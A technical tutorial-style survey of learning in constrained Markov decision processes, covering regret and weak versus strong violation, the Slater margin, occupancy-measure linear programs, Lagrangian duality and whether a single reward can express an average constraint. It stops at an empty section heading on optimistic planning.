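# Learning a reward-maximising policy under an average utility constraint in an unknown Markov decision process

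## The learning problem and how success is measured

Constrained reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to maximise its reward while keeping another quantity within a limit, in an environment whose workings it does not know at the start. The agent can be any program that makes a sequence of decisions, such as a robot's controller or the scheduler in a radio transmitter. After each decision it receives two numbers, a reward and a utility. The utility only has to reach a preset threshold on average.

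The problem is modelled as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Papers on learning still cite Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, as their starting point. Altman considered a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping the others within fixed limits. Engineers had used the idea well before the book. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) described how Arizona chose maintenance for its 7,400 miles of highway. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later paper on the same system, the method minimised the total cost of keeping the network at specified standards. It saved 14 million dollars in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget.

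Arizona had a probabilistic model of how its roads decay, but a radio transmitter often has no such model of its surroundings and has to learn. In *Q-Learning Algorithms for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Randomized Monotone Policies*, Djonin and Krishnamurthy studied a transmitter that decides, in each time slot, how many bits to send from each of its antennas. The power needed rises steeply with the number of bits sent, but sending too slowly lengthens the queue in the buffer and increases the delay. The transmitter must minimise average power while keeping average delay under a limit, without knowing the statistics of the channel or the incoming traffic. Salodkar, Karandikar and Borkar (2007) posed the same trade-off for several users who share one uplink, each with its own delay requirement.

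### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice. At each step the environment is in one of $S$ states, the agent picks one of $A$ actions, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, which most of the theory uses, the process restarts from the same initial state $s_1$ after every $H$ steps. The probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ is $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$, and the reward is $r_h(s,a)$. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a utility $g_h(s,a)$ and a threshold $b$. Reward and utility usually lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so each totals between 0 and $H$ over an episode.

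A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. (The rule may involve chance, and under a constraint the best policy sometimes has to.) The value function is the total reward that an agent following $\pi$ can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode:

$$V^{\pi}_{r,h}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=h}^{H} r_i(s_i,a_i)\;\Big|\;s_h=s\Big].$$

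The Q-function is the same expectation with the first action held fixed as well. The agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards, which gives

$$Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}_{r,h+1}(s').$$

This is a Bellman equation. Someone who knows the transition probabilities can use it to work backwards from step $H$. No reward comes after step $H$, so the Q-values there are the rewards at that step. Averaging them over the policy's action probabilities gives the values at step $H$, those give the Q-values at step $H-1$, and so on back to the start. Replacing $r$ with $g$ gives the expected total utility. From here on, $V_r^\pi$ and $V_g^\pi$ without a step or state mean the values at the start of an episode.

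With these symbols the problem takes one line. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g^{\pi}\ge b .$$

Many papers set an upper bound on expected cost instead of a lower bound on expected utility. The two constraints are equivalent, because if the cost of a step is $1-g$, an expected utility of at least $b$ is an expected cost of at most $H-b$.

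The agent knows $b$ and the sets of states and actions, but not $P$, $r$ or $g$. Some analyses, including *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), assume that the agent also knows the reward and the cost and must learn only the transitions, on the grounds that the results extend easily to the case where all three are unknown.

### What the agent sees in one episode

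Before each episode, the agent chooses a policy using its data from earlier episodes. The episode starts in $s_1$. At each step, the agent observes the state, draws an action from the policy, and receives the reward and utility for that state and action. The environment then draws the next state. After $H$ steps, the episode ends, the agent adds the new data to its records, and the environment resets.

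The agent learns directly only about the states it reaches and the actions it takes there. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine just played. In a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, one episode visits only 20 of the 800 combinations of state, action and step. The agent also never observes $V_g^\pi$, the expected total utility that the constraint applies to. It sees only the total from each episode, which may be far from the expectation.

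So the agent cannot check whether a policy meets the constraint before trying it, unless it starts with some information. Ding and colleagues conclude that without such information, one cannot require every policy the agent tries to meet the constraint. They allow violations but require the total violation to be small.

### Two meanings of "on average"

In the episodic problem, the average is an expectation. It is the mean total utility per episode over many runs of one fixed policy from the same start, with transitions sampled anew each time. This mean must be at least $b$.

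Some tasks have no natural end, and for them the average runs over time. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that acts forever without a reset. The long-run average utility of a policy is

$$J_g^{\pi}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with $J_r^\pi$ defined likewise, and the agent maximises $J_r^\pi$ subject to $J_g^\pi\ge b$, where $b$ is now a threshold per step. Here a bad hour can offset a good hour within the same run. If the policy leads every run into the same recurring set of states, each run's own time average settles at $J_g^\pi$, and the operator of a single transmitter will actually experience the average that the constraint refers to. An expectation over episodes carries no such promise for any one episode.

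A third convention, discounting, gives later steps geometrically smaller weights. Yu and colleagues note that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the long-run average. For example, if the utility is 1 for the first 20 steps and 0 afterwards, the weighted average with a discount factor of 0.9 is about 0.88, but the long-run average is zero.

### What an expected constraint leaves open

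Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps, each step has a utility of 1 if it is free of safety violations and 0 otherwise, and $b=975$. The policy may then commit 25 violations per episode on average. A policy that commits none in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten has a mean utility of 990, which is above the threshold. Yet one episode in ten has four times the permitted average number of violations. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives this example in terms of cost. A more extreme policy, which commits a violation at every step in one episode out of forty and none in the others, also meets the constraint exactly.

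Tetteh and Fleming tested whether trained agents also meet a cost limit on average while far exceeding it in their worst episodes. They ran each learned policy for 100 episodes of simulated navigation, with a cost limit of 25, and averaged the cost of the ten worst episodes. On one task, policies trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard neural-network method, had a mean cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. But these policies hardly did the task, earning a return of 2.9, while three other methods earned about 25. Those three had mean costs of 47 to 52, so they exceeded the limit even on average. These results show that a policy can meet the limit on average and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. They are weaker evidence about policies that also perform the task well, because none of the policies tested on the navigation tasks both met the mean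 limit and earned a high return.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a cleaner illustration, without learning error. An agent chooses repeatedly between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right, which ends both. Suppose the expected damage must be at most 5. An agent that goes left with probability 5/6 each time averages 5 units of damage and 5 of reward, as does an agent that goes left exactly five times and then right. The two are equally good by the standard of the constrained problem, but the first does more than 5 units of damage in about a third of its episodes and more than 10 in about 13 per cent, while the second never does more than 5.

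Researchers who want a stronger guarantee than a bound on average utility use a different constraint. Let $G$ be the total utility of one episode. A chance constraint, as in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), limits the probability of a bad episode by requiring $\Pr(G\ge b)\ge 1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists the almost-sure version, $\Pr(G\ge b)=1$. Both versions constrain a total, so many good steps can offset one terrible step. For an agent that must never enter some region, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains the largest cost at any step of the episode.

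The expected constraint is therefore a reasonable way to define safety when harms accumulate and can offset one another, as with power use, delay or machine wear. It is unsuitable for a harm that must never happen, unless the threshold is strict enough to rule that harm out.

### Regret and violation

Suppose the agent plays $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, for $T=KH$ steps in all. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that meets the constraint. Regret is the expected reward the agent gave up by not playing $\pi^*$ from the start:

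$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

An agent that never improves has regret proportional to $K$. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly, typically like $\sqrt K$, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero.

When there is only a reward to maximise, no term of this sum can be negative, because the sum compares expected rewards, not the rewards an agent happens to collect, and no policy has a higher expected reward than the best one. With a constraint, $\pi^*$ is the best only among policies that meet the threshold, and a policy that ignores the threshold may well earn more. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the regret of an episode can therefore be negative. Since an agent can have low regret because it violates the constraint, every result in the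 field pairs regret with a measure of violation.

The most common one is weak violation:

$$\text{Weak violation}(K)=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(b-V_g^{\pi_k}\big)\Big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum comes first and the clipping afterwards, so a surplus in one episode cancels a shortfall in another. Strong violation clips each episode before adding:

$$\text{Strong violation}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[b-V_g^{\pi_k}\big]_+ .$$

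Weak and strong violation can differ greatly, because only weak violation lets a surplus of utility in one episode offset a shortfall in another. Suppose the threshold is 5 and $\pi^*$ earns an expected reward of 6 with a utility of 5. A reckless policy earns 8 with a utility of 3, and a timid one earns 4 with a utility of 7. An agent that alternates between the reckless and timid policies for 100 episodes has zero regret and zero weak violation. Its strong violation is 100, because it falls 2 short in each of 50 episodes. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes this alternating pattern and points out that driving too carefully in one episode does not undo a crash in the one before.

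Weak violation is still the right measure for some purposes, such as when all the learning happens in a simulator and the agent picks one of its $K$ policies at random at the end. The expected utility of that pick is the average of the $V_g^{\pi_k}$, which is at least $b$ minus $1/K$ times the weak violation. If the weak violation grows like $\sqrt K$, any shortfall below $b$ vanishes as $K$ grows. However, this expectation also averages over the random choice of policy. Someone who draws once from the alternating agent's policies and keeps the result has an even chance of getting the reckless one.

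A bound on strong violation is more informative because it limits how many episodes can miss the constraint by a given amount. If the bound is $10\sqrt K$, the shortfalls over 10,000 episodes total at most 1,000, so at most 2,000 episodes, a fifth of them, can have fallen short by more than half a unit. Over a million episodes, the limit is 2 per cent. Müller and colleagues clip the terms of the regret in the same way, though they grant that clipping only the violations may be enough in practice. Earning more reward than $\pi^*$ does no harm as long as surpluses in some episodes cannot cancel violations in others.

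The strictest standard in common use leaves nothing to add up. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, require

$$\Pr\big(V_g^{\pi_k}\ge b\ \text{ for every } k=1,\dots,K\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

This formula involves two kinds of chance. The $V_g^{\pi_k}$ inside is an expectation over the randomness within an episode, while the probability outside is over the data the agent happens to collect while learning. With $\delta=0.01$, at least 99 of 100 repetitions of the whole learning process would, on average, contain only policies whose expected utility reaches the threshold. Individual episodes under those policies can still fall short, as in the case of the 100 violations. The same paper has a milder target, "bounded" violation, under which the weak total, which allows offsetting, stays below a constant however long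 the agent learns.

Without resets there are no episodes to compare, so Yu and colleagues sum over steps, using the reward and utility the agent received. In this report's notation, their measures are $\sum_t (J_r^{*}-r(s_t,a_t))$ and $\sum_t (b-g(s_t,a_t))$, where $J_r^*$ is the long-run average reward of the best stationary policy that meets the constraint. Either sum can be negative by chance.

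### Room to manoeuvre: the Slater margin and the baseline policy

How hard the constraint is to learn depends on how much slack the environment offers. The Slater margin is the largest amount by which any policy can exceed the threshold:

$$\rho=\max_{\pi}V_g^{\pi}-b .$$

The Slater condition is the assumption that $\rho>0$. Liu, Li and Yang define the margin $\rho$ as the largest amount by which any policy exceeds the threshold. Others, like Ding and colleagues, assume that some policy exceeds it by a fixed positive amount, which is an equivalent condition. With several utilities, a single policy must exceed all the thresholds at once, and the margin is calculated from the smallest amount by which it exceeds any of them.

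The assumption is needed because the agent works with estimates. If its estimate of a policy's utility may be wrong by up to 0.5, it can protect itself by aiming for $b+0.5$, but only if some policy achieves that utility. Fairly rough estimates are enough when $\rho$ is 2, but when $\rho$ is 0.01 the agent needs very precise ones, and therefore much more data, before it can tell that any policy meets the constraint. When $\rho=0$, no finite amount of data leaves a margin for error.

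The Slater condition guarantees only that a policy with slack exists, and the agent may not know which policy that is. A baseline policy $\pi_0$ is one that the agent knows before learning starts, with $V_g^{\pi_0}=b+d$ for a margin $0<d\le\rho$. Satisfying the constraint in every episode requires such a policy or similar prior knowledge, because the agent has no data before the first episode. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safe exploration without prior knowledge generally ill-posed, since nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. They assume a rough model of the environment, for instance from a simulator or old data, with a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy meets the constraint with slack in every environment within that bound.

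Liu, Zhou and colleagues show that an agent that knows a baseline policy can, with high probability, avoid any constraint violation. They also prove that violation is bounded when the agent knows only how much slack some policy has, and not the policy itself.

### Goals for the policy the agent hands over

Regret and violation keep account of the whole learning process. Often the only thing that matters is the policy at the end of it, for example when training takes place in a simulator or on a closed test track. The usual question is then how many episodes the agent needs before it can return a policy within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best. Liu, Li and Yang distinguish two versions of the goal. Under relaxed feasibility the returned policy must satisfy, with high probability,

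$$V_r^{\pi}\ge V_r^{\pi^*}-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad V_g^{\pi}\ge b-\varepsilon .$$

Under strict feasibility, the condition on the reward is the same, but the utility must satisfy $V_g^{\pi}\ge b$ with no allowance. With $b=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a policy with an expected utility of 4.95 passes the relaxed test but fails the strict one. To meet the strict condition, the agent must aim above the threshold to cover its estimation error, which requires more data when the Slater margin is small.

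Neither goal restricts what the agent does during training. It can meet strict feasibility even after violating the constraint in half of its training episodes. Conversely, an agent that always follows its baseline policy satisfies the constraint in every episode but may never come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward.

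## How a constraint changes the best policy

Suppose for now that the agent knows the transition probabilities, the reward and the utility, so it only has to compute the best policy. Even in this easier problem, a constraint changes what the best policy looks like and how to find it.

### Planning with a reward alone

Without a constraint, a planner can use backward induction. The planner works back from step $H$, as when evaluating a fixed policy, but takes the best action in each state instead of averaging over the policy's actions:

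$$V^*_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{h+1}(s')\Big],\qquad V^*_{H+1}(s)=0.$$

A problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has $4^{200}$ deterministic policies, but backward induction finds the best one by scoring 800 combinations of state, action and step.

The method works because the best way to continue from a state depends only on that state and the number of steps left. The policy it produces does not need to randomise. It is greedy, meaning that it takes a highest-scoring action at every state and step, and the same policy is best from every starting state.

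### Why the greedy choice fails under a constraint

A simple example has one state, one step and two actions. "Fast" has a reward of 1 and a utility of 0. "Careful" has a reward of 0.4 and a utility of 1. The expected utility must be at least $b=0.6$.

If the agent plays careful with probability $p$, its expected utility is $p$ and its expected reward is $1-0.6p$. Playing careful more often lowers the reward, so the best policy does it only as often as the constraint requires. It plays careful with probability 0.6 and earns 0.64. The only deterministic policy that meets the constraint always plays careful and earns 0.4. Randomising therefore raises expected reward by 0.24, and no rule that picks the single best action can find the best policy.

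With more than one state, the best policy can also depend on how likely the agent is to start in each state. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes an agent that starts in a left-hand state with probability $\beta$ and in a right-hand state otherwise. On the left, staying brings no reward or utility, while moving brings a reward of 1 and a utility of −1. On the right, the agent has no choice and receives a reward of 1 and a utility of 1. Only the first step counts, and the expected utility must be at least zero. When the agent is on the left, it may move with probability at most 0.25 if $\beta=0.8$ and at most 2/3 if $\beta=0.6$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 or less, it may always move.

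An agent standing on the left has the same options with the same consequences in all three cases. Its best policy still differs, because the utility it would have earned by starting on the right offsets some of its moves, so no single policy is best for every starting distribution. Backward induction cannot account for this offset, because it bases each state's action only on what follows from that state.

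### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The way round this is to choose how often the agent does each thing, instead of choosing actions state by state. The occupancy measure of a policy is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$:

$$q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr(s_h=s,\;a_h=a\mid \pi).$$

Expected reward and expected utility are both weighted sums of these probabilities, for example $V_r^\pi=\sum_{h,s,a}q^\pi_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$. Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure, however. The probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. These are the flow equations:

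$$\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for } h=2,\dots,H,$$

with $\sum_a q_1(s,a)$ equal to 1 for the starting state $s_1$ and 0 for every other state. Any non-negative $q$ that satisfies them belongs to some policy. As Efroni and colleagues set out, the planning problem then becomes a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\max_{q\ge 0}\;\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,g_h(s,a)\ge b\ \text{ and the flow equations.}$$

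The problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 800 variables, 200 flow equations and one utility constraint, which is small for a standard solver. To recover the policy, the planner divides the probability of each state and action by the total for the state:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}q_h(s,a')}.$$

In states that the agent never reaches, the policy can choose any action. In the two-action example, the program maximises $q(\text{fast})+0.4\,q(\text{careful})$, where the two probabilities add to 1 and $q(\text{careful})\ge0.6$. The solution is $q(\text{fast})=0.4$ and $q(\text{careful})=0.6$, and these are also the policy's action probabilities.

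The same division shows why remembering the past does not help. A policy that bases its choices on the whole history also has an occupancy measure. Applying the division to that measure gives a policy that uses only the current state and step and has the same expected reward and utility.

With $n$ constraints, some best policy randomises in at most $n$ states, a result Szepesvári cites from Altman's book. In an episodic problem, each pair of state and step counts as one state. Suppose each episode leads with equal probability to a busy road or a quiet one. Careful driving lowers the reward from 1 to 0.4 on the busy road, as before, but only to 0.8 on the quiet one. With $b=0.6$, the best policy drives carefully all the time on the quiet road and with probability 0.2 on the busy one, for an expected reward of 0.84. Requiring a utility of 0.6 on each road separately would reduce the expected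 reward to 0.76.

Even this much randomness is unacceptable in some applications. Szepesvári points out that a website that randomly chooses what a customer sees will face questions about accountability and reproducibility. But requiring a deterministic policy makes planning much harder. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution.

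Feinberg's proof uses the problem of finding a route through a network that visits each of $N$ points exactly once and returns to the start. Each point becomes a state, each link becomes an action, and every departure from the start earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a deterministic policy that returns to the start every $m$ steps earns a total discounted reward of $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. Two constraints can force this total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, which a deterministic policy achieves only if it follows such a route.

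### The Lagrangian and strong duality

A linear program for a large problem may be too big to solve, so many methods turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. They use the Lagrangian, which adds the surplus of utility to the reward with a weight $\lambda\ge0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^{\pi}+\lambda\,(V_g^{\pi}-b).$$

Müller and colleagues write the Lagrangian for a fixed $\lambda$ as the value of $\pi$ in an MDP with the single reward $r_h+\lambda(g_h-b/H)$, so backward induction can maximise it. Call the maximum $\mathcal D(\lambda)$. It is at least the best constrained reward, because $\pi^*$ meets the constraint and the added term therefore cannot lower its score. The dual problem is to find the multiplier $\lambda^*$ that minimises this upper bound. Strong duality means that the smallest bound equals the best constrained reward.

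In the two-action example, always playing fast scores $1-0.6\lambda$ and always playing careful scores $0.4+0.4\lambda$. The larger of these scores is smallest at $\lambda=0.6$, where both equal 0.64. This is also the reward of the best constrained policy.

Textbook proofs of strong duality assume that the objective is concave, but expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it presses a button at both of two steps and 0 otherwise. The state after the first step records whether it pressed. If the agent presses with probability $x$ at the first step and, having pressed, with probability $y$ at the second, its expected reward is $xy$. Always pressing earns 1 and never pressing earns 0, but the policy halfway between them, with $x=y=0.5$, earns 0.25, which is less than their average of 0.5.

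Averaging occupancy measures avoids the loss. An agent could toss a coin before the episode to choose one of the two policies, then follow it throughout. Its expected reward would be 0.5, and its occupancy measure would be the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. The policy with this average occupancy measure has $x=0.5$ and $y=1$, and it also has an expected reward of 0.5 without a coin toss before the episode.

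*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) bases its proof on this property. The proof first shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the threshold. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two thresholds gives the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy meets the average of the two thresholds and earns the average of the two rewards, so the best reward at the average threshold is at least that high. Under the Slater condition, a standard theorem then gives strong duality.

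Efroni and colleagues cite Altman's book for strong duality in CMDPs. Paternain and colleagues prove it for continuous states and actions, with discounted totals. They also show that little is lost by using a neural network for the policy, if the network can closely approximate any policy. If the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the target policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, the two occupancy measures differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This guarantee is weak for long horizons. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 in each state allows a difference of 1 between the occupancy measures, which is half the largest possible difference.

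Strong duality can fail when a policy must meet the constraint under every transition model in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a gap between the primal and dual optimal values. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single model. With several models, a policy can have a different occupancy measure under each one, so the averaging argument does not apply.

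### How large the multiplier can be

The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the best achievable reward falls as the utility threshold rises. In the two-action example, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the best reward from 0.64 to 0.58, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.6 per unit of utility. The example with two roads has the same multiplier. With this multiplier, the utility gained by driving carefully on the quiet road clearly outweighs the 0.2 loss in reward, while on the busy road the agent is indifferent between driving carefully and not.

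Strong duality also limits the size of $\lambda^*$. Let $\bar\pi$ be any policy that exceeds the threshold. Since $\mathcal D(\lambda^*)$ is the highest score any policy can reach at $\lambda^*$,

$$V_r^{\pi^*}=\mathcal D(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;V_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda^*(V_g^{\bar\pi}-b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\bar\pi}}{V_g^{\bar\pi}-b}.$$

Ding and colleagues state the bound as the reward given up by following $\bar\pi$, divided by the margin of $\bar\pi$. If $\bar\pi$ always plays careful in the two-action example, the bound is $(0.64-0.4)/0.4=0.6$. This bound is exact because always playing careful is one of the policies with the highest score at $\lambda^*$.

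A learning agent does not know these rewards, but it knows they lie between 0 and $H$, which gives the looser bound $H/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the Slater margin. If the agent also knows a positive lower limit on $\rho$, it can search for the multiplier within a finite interval. The looser bound can be far above the true multiplier, which is 0.6 in the example. The bound there is 2.5, and it would be 100 if the threshold rose to 0.99, although the true multiplier would not change.

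### Knowing the right weight is not enough

In the two-action example, no fixed weight singles out the right policy, so an ordinary reinforcement learning method that maximises the combined reward can fail to find it even when $\lambda^*$ is known. At any weight below 0.6, the best response is always to play fast, and at any weight above 0.6 it is always to play careful. At exactly 0.6, every mixture scores 0.64. The right policy then maximises the combined reward, but so do the policy that always breaks the constraint and the one that gives up reward by being more careful than necessary.

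Szepesvári calls the mistake the scalarization fallacy and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, Alice breaks even on average whatever strategy she uses. But Bob has nothing to gain from changing his own strategy only if Alice also plays each move with equal probability. Similarly, the best constrained policy is a highest-scoring policy at $\lambda^*$ that also leaves no reason to change the multiplier.

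Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a more practical example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. If the agent always chooses between its two options with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the problem.

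The agent now earns 1 point per step at the base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ points per step in the regions. If both weights are below 1, it returns to base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If either exceeds 1, it stays permanently in the region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same. The best constrained policies provably always maximise the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, but here both weights equal 1 at $\lambda^*$, so every policy does, and knowing $\lambda^*$ doesn't help find the right one.

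### Can a single reward express a constraint?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári argues that constrained problems count against the hypothesis if it means that one reward function is enough for any problem. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic best policy, whatever its reward, while a constrained problem may have only randomised ones. In the two-action example, any reward function, not just a weighted sum, must make fast better, careful better or the two equal, so none makes the mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 the only best policy.

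*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the argument to animals that must gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget. The difficulty arises when a drive takes the form of a limit. The paper grants that having several drives is not a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history records everything the agent observed and did. They prove that a reward function, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The ranking in a constrained problem can violate two of them.

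One is independence, which requires that if A ranks above B, mixing both with the same third option does not reverse the order. Suppose A is the best policy of the two-action example and B is the policy that always plays fast. A ranks higher because B breaks the constraint. Suppose each is then mixed with the policy that always plays careful, with weight 0.4 on the original policy and 0.6 on careful. The mixture with B is the optimal mixture and earns 0.64. The mixture with A plays careful more often than the constraint requires and earns 0.496, so the order reverses.

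The other is continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the one in between. Here the optimal policy ranks first, always careful second and always fast last. Any mixture that gives always fast some weight breaks the constraint and ranks below always careful. A mixture that gives always fast no weight is just the optimal policy, which ranks above always careful, so no mixture is equally as good as always careful.

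One could conclude from this that an average constraint is not a coherent goal, rather than that the hypothesis is false. Bowling and colleagues state what a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, but do not take a side. The two sides disagree about whether a goal can be about an average directly. Maximising expected reward means scoring each history and averaging the scores, so a single fast run has the same value whatever the agent would have done on other occasions. A constraint on expected utility limits how often fast runs happen, without permitting or forbidding any single one. An engineer who has to limit average power has a goal of this second kind, and it would be odd to call it irrational. But a strict constraint also implies that a shortfall of 0.001 outweighs any gain in reward, which is less natural.

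### Putting the multiplier in the state

The argument that a single reward is not enough assumes the agent sees only the original state. With memory, the agent in the monitoring problem needs no randomness. It can go to the first region, stay one more step, return to base, and then do the same with the second region, so that it again spends a third of its time in each place.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues obtain this kind of switching by treating the multiplier $\lambda$ as part of the state. In training, the agent learns a policy that maximises the combined reward for each of many values of $\lambda$. In use, it measures its average utility over a block of steps and raises $\lambda$ if the average fell below the threshold or lowers it if the average exceeded the threshold, so $\lambda$ in effect records how far the agent has fallen behind. The agent then uses the new value to choose its actions.

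Suppose the agent faces the two-action choice indefinitely. $\lambda$ starts at 0, and after each step it rises by 0.1 times the shortfall in utility or falls by 0.1 times the surplus, so each fast step adds 0.06 and each careful step subtracts 0.04. After ten fast steps $\lambda$ reaches 0.6, where the two actions tie. If the agent plays careful when they tie, it then repeats a cycle of three careful steps and two fast ones, with an average utility of 0.6 and an average reward of 0.64.

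The general theorem assumes that the Slater condition holds, rewards are bounded, and each block gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run utility. Under these assumptions, the long-run average utility meets the threshold with probability one, and the expected average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy in use at any moment is close to optimal. In the example, that policy is either always fast or always careful. If the agent stopped updating the multiplier, it would keep following one of the two, so it has to continue the updates for as long as it acts.

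In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four respective regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no separate reward to maximise, so the runs tested only whether the method meets constraints, not how much reward it gives up to meet them.

This does not quite support the reward hypothesis, because the agent never maximises one fixed reward. The combined reward changes with $\lambda$, and the rule that changes $\lambda$ is not part of what the agent was trained to maximise. Two later methods come closer, since they let an ordinary learning algorithm maximise one reward, although they need a larger set of states. Yu and colleagues put a running record of the constraint in the state and alter the reward according to how each step changes a penalty on that record. Their adjustment stays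 bounded, which their regret analysis requires. They contrast this with an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, which makes the reward minus infinity once the record shows a violation and so aims to satisfy the constraint in every run.

### Tuning a penalty weight instead

Many engineers simply subtract a penalty for low utility from the reward, try several weights on the penalty and keep the agent that behaves acceptably. The objection about randomness is much weaker in large problems. Suppose each episode leads with equal probability to one of 100 states, and being careful reduces the reward by a different amount in each. As the weight rises, the greedy policy becomes careful in one state after another, and its expected utility rises in steps of 0.01. So for any achievable threshold, some weight gives a policy that meets it with at most 0.01 to spare. Paternain and colleagues observe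 that varying the weight traces out the same set of best trade-offs between reward and utility as varying the threshold.

But they add that the relation between the two is not simple, and that finding the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, similarly says that a weight means nothing on its own and that its effect is hard to predict. In the two-action example, the expected utility stays at 0 as the weight rises from 0 to 0.59, but is 1 once the weight reaches 0.61. *Position* also warns that a weighted sum can miss some trade-offs, but this does not happen in a CMDP with randomised policies, because every best trade-off there maximises some weighted sum, though it may tie with others.

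The right weight also depends on the environment, which the agent does not know and which may change. Suppose an engineer chooses a weight of 0.62, at which the agent always plays careful, and the reward for careful then falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The weight at which the two actions tie rises to 0.7, so the retrained agent always plays fast and its utility drops from 1 to 0. A utility threshold of 0.6 needs no adjustment after the same change. The best constrained policy still plays careful with probability 0.6, and its average reward is now 0.58.

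## Optimistic planning with a linear program

An agent that does not know its environment could estimate the transition probabilities, reward and utility from its data, solve the planner's linear program with these estimates, follow the resulting policy for one episode and repeat. This can fail because the agent gets data only about the actions it takes, so it may never correct a wrong estimate. A common remedy is optimism, which works when the agent only maximises reward, and also under a constraint if the agent can accept some violations while it learns.

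### Optimism with a reward alone

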